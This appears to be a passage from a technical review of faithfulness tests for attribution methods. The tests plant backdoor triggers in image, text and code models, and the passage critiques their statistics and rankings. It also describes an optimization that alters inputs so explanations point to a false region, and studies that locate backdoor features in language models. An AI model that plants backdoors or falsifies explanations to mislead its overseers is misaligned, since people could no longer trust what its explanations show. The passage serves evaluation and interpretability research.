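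To see why such small effects pass, suppose the output rises by equal amounts across 92 images. Shuffling the images makes the average difference between neighboring outputs 31 times as large, whether the total rise is 90 percentage points or 0.01. A deterministic model will usually give similar outputs for nearly identical images, so almost any smooth response looks different from its shuffled versions.

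The test has the opposite problem on short series. The p-value is the share of possible orders that score at least as high as the observed one. Five steps have only 120 possible orders, so the p-value can't fall below 1/120, or 0.0083, however many shuffles the software performs. That is just under the threshold of 0.01. Four steps have only 24 orders, so the p-value can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.042, and the series can never pass.

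Shuffling does not solve the problem of shared trends either. The curves for explanations A, C and D all rise whenever the model curve rises, so no other order gives a higher correlation. All three get a p-value of 0.0083, even though C covers almost none of the trigger and D does not use the model.

### Rank correlation and the area between the curves

A tester can use the Spearman rank correlation instead of Pearson's. *Time to Focus* (2022), a comparison of explanation methods for time series, uses both. A third option is the area between the curves, which the next table shows as the average gap per step.

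| Explanation | Pearson | Spearman | Pearson, changes only | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.593 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.985 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.10 |

Rank correlation is useful when the probability jumps suddenly, because it can be high even if the coverage doesn't jump by a matching amount. But it also counts tiny differences as much as large ones. Suppose the probabilities are 0.001, 0.002, 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997, and the corresponding coverage values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The last three probabilities are practically equal, but their slight fall lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.60, while the Pearson correlation is 0.98. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places before ranking them would avoid this.

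The average gap is the only measure in the table that separates A from C. However, using it assumes that a probability of 0.6 should go with a coverage of 0.6, which the definition of faithfulness doesn't require. If a model relies on six pixels of a 64-pixel trigger, its explanation should have low coverage, and the gap would penalize the explanation for that. In EMT the comparison makes no sense, because one curve measures loss and the other measures a share of features.

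The area under a curve is a more natural score in deletion tests, where both curves can be probabilities. For instance, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. For a trend test, a Pearson or Spearman correlation together with the coverage is easier to interpret than an area.

### Averaging, flat curves and combined scores

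With many test inputs, the tester can average the curves and then compute one correlation, or compute a correlation for each input and average those. The results can differ a lot. Suppose the probability for one image jumps from 0 to 1 at the second of five steps, but its coverage makes the same jump only at the last. For another image, the coverage jumps at the second step and the probability at the last. Each image has a correlation of 0.25. The averaged curves are both 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so their correlation is 1, even though the explanation changed at the wrong step for both images.

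Penzel and Denzler attribute differences between their averaged and individual scores to changes that begin at different points in different images. Averaging first does reduce noise, which otherwise pulls individual correlations toward zero. The tester should still plot the individual correlations, since an average of 0.5 could mean moderate scores for every image, or excellent scores for half of them and scores near zero for the rest.

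Nearly flat curves also cause trouble. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) notes that the Pearson correlation is unstable when a series has almost no variance. Suppose an explanation marks 50 pixels of a 100-pixel trigger at every step except one, where it marks 51. With the model curve from the first example, the correlation is 0.59 if the extra pixel appears at the last step and -0.70 if it appears at the first.

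The tester should set a minimum range for each curve in advance. If the model curve is too flat, the tester can't use that input to test any method and should drop it for all of them. If only the explanation curve is too flat, the result should count as a failure, like an undefined score in EMT.

He and colleagues average the PTT, EMBT and EMT scores with equal weight, and they look for methods that do well in all three. A high average does not guarantee that, since scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have the same mean as three scores of 0.6. PTT and EMBT also share a trigger, a white square, so an explanation method that happens to suit it benefits twice. Scores also vary more in some tests than in others, and the test with the widest spread will dominate the ranking. Reporting the three scores separately, with the lowest one marked, fits their aim better.

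### Scores from random perturbations

Some older tests also correlate importance with changes in the output, but they change random parts of the input instead of following a series of steps. The best known is Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

1. Choose 100 random sets of $n$ features from one input.
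2. For each set $S$, change its features to zero and record the drop in the output.
3. Add up the importance scores of the features in $S$.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the 100 drops and the 100 sums.
5. Repeat for other values of $n$, from one feature to about 80% of them, and average each correlation over about a thousand inputs.

The random sets have no order, so they don't share a trend. The interval is also much narrower with 100 sets than with five checkpoints. For a correlation of 0.8, it runs from 0.72 to 0.86. The explanation also doesn't affect which features the tester removes. But the altered inputs are as unlike the model's training data as those in a deletion test.

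The result depends heavily on $n$. Occlusion that removes one feature at a time is perfect for $n=1$ by construction, but its correlation fell as $n$ grew in every experiment by Ancona and colleagues. They recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effect of many features. They also prove that none of the methods they studied can satisfy the property exactly for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't represent how features interact.

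The size of the removed pieces also affects the scores. In *Restricting the Flow* (2020), Sensitivity-n scores lay in the lowest tenth of the scale, too close together to separate the methods, until larger tiles raised them to about 30%. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) removes whole segments of the image because there are far fewer segments than pixels, so 100 random sets represent the possible combinations better.

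Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error. If the tester subtracts a random amount $I$ from the input $x$, and $\Phi$ contains the importance scores per unit of change, infidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the drop that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual drop. Suppose three perturbations lower the output by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. An explanation that predicts these drops exactly has an infidelity of 0. Another that predicts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 still has a correlation of 1, but its infidelity is 0.095. Infidelity therefore detects the kind of error that gave C its high score.

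Infidelity requires scores in the right units, which not all methods provide. A gradient gives the change in output per unit of input, while Integrated Gradients gives each feature's whole contribution, so Yeh and colleagues advise comparing methods only within each kind. They also prove that the best explanation depends on the perturbation. Very small changes to single features favor the plain gradient, setting single features to zero favors Occlusion, and a particular way of choosing random sets favors Shapley values. A ranking by infidelity thus partly reflects how well each method's assumptions match the tester's perturbations.

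### How much the settings can change a ranking

Evidence from other faithfulness tests suggests that choices like these often decide the outcome. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings from deletion and insertion tests depend heavily on the value used to replace removed features. *AttributionLab* (2023) finds that the two tests agree only partly with known correct scores when the altered inputs are unlike the training data.

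A tester could also exploit this. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) treats it as an optimization problem in which the tester searches the settings that researchers consider acceptable for the one that gives a chosen explanation method its highest score. The published test would not look unusual, because each setting is reasonable by itself.

Trend tests involve at least as many choices. Three cut-offs for important features, three starting checkpoints, two kinds of correlation and two ways of averaging make 36 versions of one test. If a method comes first in only four of them, reporting just one of those four is misleading. No accepted protocol limits the choice. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use.

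In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett and colleagues found that existing faithfulness scores were unreliable for the model they tested. They recommend using several scores and studying how each could be tricked. Sarpong and Commey add that testers should report disagreements among the scores, which a combined score hides.

### What to report

A reader can judge a trend test if the report contains the following:

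- plots of the model curve and each explanation curve, with the number of steps, inputs and training runs;
- the correlation of the levels and of the step-to-step changes, with its spread over inputs and runs;
- the coverage at the first and last steps, next to the level expected by chance;
- the same figures for random, fixed and edge-based explanations;
- the number of flat curves and how the tester counted them;
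- a separate score for each test, and whether the tester averaged before or after correlating;
- the settings the tester fixed in advance, and the results under any others the tester tried.

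## What the tests say about particular explanation methods

He et al. ran their three trend tests on image, text and security models and averaged the PTT, EMBT and EMT correlations for each explanation method. Integrated Gradients and Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared had the best averages most often. The paper reports averages only for the leading methods, and the table lists them.

| Data | Integrated Gradients | Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared | Occlusion | Other methods |
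|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 | |
| Film reviews | 0.82 | 0.49 | | SmoothGrad 0.75, VarGrad 0.72, SmoothGrad-Squared 0.68, DeepLIFT 0.50 |
| PDF malware | | 0.63 | | Saliency 0.66 |
| Vulnerable code | 0.45 | 0.30 | | |
| Segmentation | 0.68 | | | |

The best score on vulnerable code was 0.45, below the 0.5 threshold that He and colleagues set for a moderate correlation. They conclude that Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared is highly faithful in all their tasks, but its scores of 0.30 on code and 0.49 on film reviews don't support that.

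Integrated Gradients did poorly on the PDF data, where every feature is either 0 or 1. He and colleagues don't give a cause, but the baseline may have contributed. With a baseline of all zeros, Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is 0. If the trigger works partly by switching features off, the method can't identify those features.

On film reviews, Android programs and source code, black-box methods generally did worse than white-box ones. He et al. note DeepLIFT as an exception on the Android data, but it is not an exception if it counts as a white-box method.

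### Scores for all ten methods

The charts in the paper give each method's correlation in each test for four image tasks. Averaging these correlations gives the following scores.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
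| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| VarGrad | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

These averages differ from the stated ones by up to 0.03, and He and colleagues don't explain why. They name Integrated Gradients, Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared and Occlusion as the top three on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but the chart values support this only for CIFAR-10. Occlusion comes sixth on MNIST and eighth on Tiny ImageNet. The top eight methods on Tiny ImageNet are within 0.07 of each other, and gaps that small mean little with so few steps in each series.

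Integrated Gradients has the strongest overall record, ranking in the top three on all four tasks. Saliency is the least consistent, with the lowest score on CIFAR-10 and, by a tiny margin, the highest on Tiny ImageNet.

Averaging the test scores can also change which method ranks first. On the segmentation task, DeepLIFT scored highest in both tests that use a trigger. Integrated Gradients has the better average only because it scored 0.880 in EMT, where DeepLIFT scored 0.600. EMT is the weakest of the three tests, and a tester who left it out would choose DeepLIFT.

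### Data complexity, model size and LIME's settings

He and colleagues attribute much of the difference between datasets to data complexity, meaning image size and the number of color channels and classes. The scores of LIME and Kernel SHAP fit this account, falling steadily from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet. Both methods approximate the model from random samples, and the approximation is probably worse on harder images.

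The other eight methods score lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but higher again on Tiny ImageNet. The average score over all ten methods is 0.76 on MNIST, 0.50 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on Tiny ImageNet. He and colleagues suggest that gradients may be less flat and less noisy on richer images, but did not test this. The checkpoints were also much further apart on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny ImageNet, which could explain some of the difference. Running the tests on one set of photographs at several sizes, with the same checkpoint schedule, would separate the two possible causes.

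To study model size, He and colleagues compared four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. These are the averages over the three tests, again from the charts.

| Network | Parameters | Integrated Gradients | Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared | Occlusion | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet121 | 7.0 million | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
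| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

The scores don't rise or fall steadily with model size, and Saliency came last of the ten methods on every network. This supports the conclusion that model size matters less than the data, at least within this range. The result may not apply to a language model with seven billion parameters, which is about 300 times as large as the ResNet50 and has a different architecture.

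The charts also contain two sets of EMBT scores for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, probably from separate training runs. Occlusion scored 0.932 in one and 0.841 in the other, while SmoothGrad scored 0.538 and 0.634. A gap of about 0.1 between two methods could therefore be due to variation between training runs.

LIME divides an image into segments and removes whole segments at a time. On CIFAR-10, its scores generally rose with the number of segments, up to about 70, and with the number of samples, up to about 500.

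The figure of 70 segments may depend on the trigger's size. With 10 segments, each contains about 102 of the image's 1,024 pixels, far more than the 16-pixel trigger. With 70, each contains about 15, roughly the size of the trigger. A tester who wants LIME to find an airplane's wings may need a different number. He et al. suggest using trend tests to choose an explanation method's settings automatically, but this could tune the method to the trigger.

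### How far the tests agree

Saliency did very well in the EMBT example (0.979) and very badly in the PTT example (-0.880). The fully trained model's flat probability curve probably lowered the PTT score. EMBT also includes checkpoints at which the model is still unsure about the trigger, so a tiny change to a trigger pixel can alter the prediction. A tester could check this explanation by using Saliency to explain the label's raw score, which doesn't level off near 1 as the probability does. If the PTT correlation rose, the flat probability curve would be the likely cause of the low score.

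The conflict is smaller over whole datasets than in these single examples. Saliency scored somewhat higher in EMBT than in PTT on MNIST (0.745 and 0.654) and Tiny ImageNet (0.849 and 0.794). On CIFAR-10 it scored poorly in both (0.375 and 0.109). On segmentation it scored much lower in EMBT (0.258) than in PTT (0.856), probably because the EMBT model curve was nearly flat.

A broader way to compare the tests is to rank all ten methods by their scores in each test and compute the rank correlation between tests. With ten methods, a correlation has to be at least about 0.65, or at most about −0.65, to be unlikely by chance.

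| Rankings compared | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBT and PTT | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| EMBT and EMT | 0.09 | -0.02 | 0.50 |
| PTT and EMT | -0.32 | -0.35 | 0.31 |
| Average of the three trend tests, and reduction test | 0.09 | -0.58 | 0.70 |
| Average of the three trend tests, and synthesis test | 0.45 | 0.55 | -0.79 |

EMBT and PTT mostly agree with each other, but neither agrees much with EMT. EMBT and PTT share a trigger, so they may give high scores to the same methods for reasons specific to that trigger. EMT also measures something different, so averaging the three tests combines two only loosely related properties.

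The trigger affects the rankings too. He and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients, Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared and Occlusion still did best with other triggers on CIFAR-10, but the scores for single tests are less consistent. In EMBT, Occlusion scored highest with both of two alternative triggers. With one, SmoothGrad scored 0.718, ahead of Integrated Gradients (0.631) and Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared (0.676). With the other, made of several squares, LIME and Kernel SHAP were slightly ahead of those last two methods. VarGrad fell from 0.483 with the usual square to 0.024 and 0.033 with these triggers.

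### Why LIME and Kernel SHAP lead the synthesis test

LIME and Kernel SHAP did far better than any other method on CIFAR-10 in the synthesis test, which keeps only the chosen pixels. They also led on Tiny ImageNet, with 10.83 and 10.99 points, while random pixels had no effect. But they had the lowest trend-test averages on that dataset.

The compact shape of their masks probably accounts for part of their lead. A tester could check this by averaging Saliency's scores within each of LIME's segments and repeating the synthesis test. If Saliency caught up with LIME, the advantage would come from the patches.

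LIME and Kernel SHAP may also have an advantage in the synthesis test because they compute their scores from similar images. Both remove parts of an image and record the model's output. Their scores may accurately describe how the model handles partly blank images but be a poor guide to what it uses in a complete one. In that case, both results would be right because the tests would be measuring different things.

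The low trend scores of LIME and Kernel SHAP could reflect their settings. If LIME used 70 segments on the 224-by-224-pixel images of Tiny ImageNet, each segment would contain about 717 pixels, 11 times as many as the trigger. Random sampling also adds noise, which lowers scores especially in EMT. But even without EMT, the two methods score lowest on Tiny ImageNet. Both average 0.54 over EMBT and PTT, compared with 0.75 for the next-lowest method.

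Deletion tests also disagree with each other about these methods. The reduction test, which removes the chosen pixels, ranks LIME and Kernel SHAP last on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Its ranking of all ten methods is fairly close to that of the trend tests on Tiny ImageNet (0.70), although random deletion beat nearly every method there. On CIFAR-10, the two rankings are closer to opposites (-0.58). Agreement between a trend test and a deletion test on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that either test is right.

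*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) argues that the bias from missing pixels is very hard to eliminate in convolutional networks, because the act of removing pixels causes it. The paper proposes Meta-Rank, which combines rankings from several experimental settings and could include other kinds of test. A combined ranking is convenient, but a method that comes first in one test and last in another would end up in the middle, so the tester would still need to see the separate rankings.

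### A check on a model that relies on backgrounds

He et al. also checked their trend tests on their model for airplanes and cats. The model relied more on the coastlines and bedrooms in the background than on the objects, so the researchers treated the whole background as the correct explanation.

Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared did better than Integrated Gradients in the trend tests on this model. He and colleagues then used SSIM to compare each method's map with a mask that was white over the background and black over the object. Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.8112 and Integrated Gradients 0.2453. In their example picture, Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared marked the blue sky, while Integrated Gradients marked both the sky and the airplane.

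The mask may be wrong for many of the pictures. When He and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, the model's accuracy was 64.55%. They seem to have counted a prediction as correct if it matched the background, judging by the order in which they list the classes. If so, the model based its prediction on the object in the other 35% of pictures, and a map that marks both the sky and the airplane could be faithful. He and colleagues accept that the model may use both, but they expect the top 10% of features to come mainly from the background.

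SSIM is also a poor measure for this purpose, because it gives high scores to maps that look like the mask. Suppose 80% of the patches in a picture lie entirely in the background. A map that marked every pixel as important would match the mask perfectly in those patches and hardly at all in the rest, so it would score about 0.80, almost as high as Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared, even though it contains no information. A fairer measure would be the share of the top-scoring pixels that lie in the background, compared with the background's share of the image.

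Even with a better mask and measure, one model and two methods provide little evidence, because a test that chose between the methods at random would agree with the mask half the time. If the preferred method also won on five independently trained models, the probability of doing so by chance would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. The models should include some that rely on objects and some that use both objects and backgrounds, because a method that always marks backgrounds would win on models like this one. Testing all ten methods would also show whether the trend tests can identify the bad ones.

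He and colleagues give another example, from their model for detecting vulnerable code. Integrated Gradients highlighted the copying function "wcscpy" and the variables it uses, while Kernel SHAP highlighted a type name and a closing parenthesis. The explanation from Integrated Gradients is more useful to a programmer, but that is only evidence that it's plausible. As He and colleagues point out, whether the code is vulnerable depends on the size of a buffer, which the snippet doesn't contain. The model was still 95% confident, so it may have relied on something a programmer would consider irrelevant.

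### From a planted trigger to natural features

A white square is an unusually easy feature to find because it is small, bright and sharp, stays in one place, and determines the prediction by itself. Features in ordinary photographs often overlap, appear in different places and jointly influence the prediction. For example, if a model can recognize an airplane by either its wings or its tail, covering one leaves the prediction unchanged, so Occlusion would give both a score near zero. Occlusion could still mark a planted square correctly, because covering the square removes the only reason for the prediction.

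EMT is the only one of the three tests that uses natural features, and its rankings are unrelated to EMBT's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He and colleagues' results therefore provide no clear evidence that methods that succeed on a trigger also succeed on natural features. They don't rule this out either, because EMT doesn't measure whether an explanation marks the right place.

A better check would use a feature that occurs in real data and has a known location, such as the colored patches in skin photographs. The tester could rank the explanation methods on those patches, then plant a white square in the same kind of network and rank them again. Similar rankings would support using the square as a substitute for real features, at least compact ones.

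The test's results also have to carry over from the backdoored copy to the original model. Yang and colleagues argue that a test should not change the model being explained, because the change could then cause a mismatch between explanation and prediction. They say their own test, BackX, meets this requirement because it uses the same backdoored model throughout. PTT meets it in the same sense. EMBT changes the model at every step, but it avoids this problem by comparing each explanation with the output of the same checkpoint.

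However, none of these tests evaluates explanations of the original model, without the backdoor. Similar accuracy on clean inputs doesn't show that the backdoored copy still uses the same features. A tester can explain the same clean inputs on both models and measure how much the important features overlap. The test results would be more relevant to the original model if the overlap is high. Low overlap could mean that the copy works differently or that the explanation method is noisy. Running the method twice on each model would help distinguish these possibilities.

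### Stability and manipulation

He and colleagues also tried to manipulate the explanations by altering the input slightly. For an image $X$, they searched for an altered image $X'$ that gave nearly the same prediction but a chosen false explanation $E_t$, by minimizing

$$100\,\lVert F(X)-F(X')\rVert^2 + 10^7\,\lVert E_t-E(F,X')\rVert^2 .$$

The part with $F$ keeps the model's output close to the original, and the part with $E$ pulls the explanation toward the false one, a square in the upper left corner. This search needs second derivatives, which are zero for a ReLU almost everywhere, so a smooth approximation replaced the ReLUs.

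The attack moved most explanations toward the false square. On CIFAR-10, it failed against Anchors and LIME, but these methods had average trend scores of only 0.23 and 0.51. Integrated Gradients scored higher, and manipulating it required larger changes to the image than manipulating Saliency, though still too small for people to notice. A good trend score on ordinary images therefore doesn't show that a method can be trusted on images altered to mislead it. This matters most in security, where the person who writes a malicious program controls the input.

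The results don't show that stability reduces faithfulness. LIME scored 0.51, below the three leading methods but well above Saliency, which was easy to manipulate and came last on CIFAR-10. Anchors' score is also hard to compare with the others, because Anchors produces a rule, which has no top 10% of scores.

LIME may also be less stable than it appeared. He and colleagues designed altered images only for Saliency and Integrated Gradients. They tested Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared on the images made for Integrated Gradients, and every other method on those made for Saliency. LIME resisted images designed to fool Saliency, but an attack designed for LIME might have succeeded.

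### Replications and language models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of He and colleagues' rankings or run all three trend tests on a transformer. He and colleagues released their code, so others could repeat the image experiments with several training runs.

BackX is the closest independent work, but it is a different test and covers mostly different methods. Yang and colleagues left out LIME, SHAP and Occlusion because they consider such methods unreliable and slow, and DeepLIFT because it lacks certain mathematical properties. BackX tests only three of He and colleagues' ten methods (Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients), so it can't confirm the low scores of LIME and Kernel SHAP.

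Trend tests have not become standard either. In a 2026 reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one randomization check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. The faithfulness measures they list are infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, retraining, and insertion and deletion. The 2025 survey *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* still describes testing faithfulness without known correct scores as notoriously challenging.

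*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes close to a trend test for language models. It compares clean transformers with backdoored ones when the trigger is in the text, which resembles the first and last steps of EMBT without the checkpoints in between. In certain attention heads, the units that pass information between words, the trigger words had much higher importance scores in the backdoored models. The attention weights rose too, but the comparison covers heads whose attention had shifted to the trigger, so the choice of heads partly guarantees that result.

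*LLM Forensics* (2026) looks for the internal features behind a backdoor linked to French text, using gradients to estimate the effect of removing each feature. Three features were among the 20 highest-scoring on 92%, 92% and 68% of 50 test prompts. But in late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps to produce the French text, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor, a problem that trigger coverage would miss. The study therefore uses the scores only alongside removal and steering. A trend test on internal features would need the same precaution, because a feature that helps to write the response will become more active as the backdoor gets stronger.

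The large gap between Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP may also be specific to He and colleagues' setup. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared importance scores with the effects of steering in GPT-2 Small, SHAP and Integrated Gradients had almost identical correlations for size (0.279 and 0.278 with the neural network probe). Their experiment measures something different from a trend test, and both methods explained a small probe rather than an image network. Still, the result suggests that Kernel SHAP's low scores on images could come from its sampling or settings rather than from Shapley values themselves.
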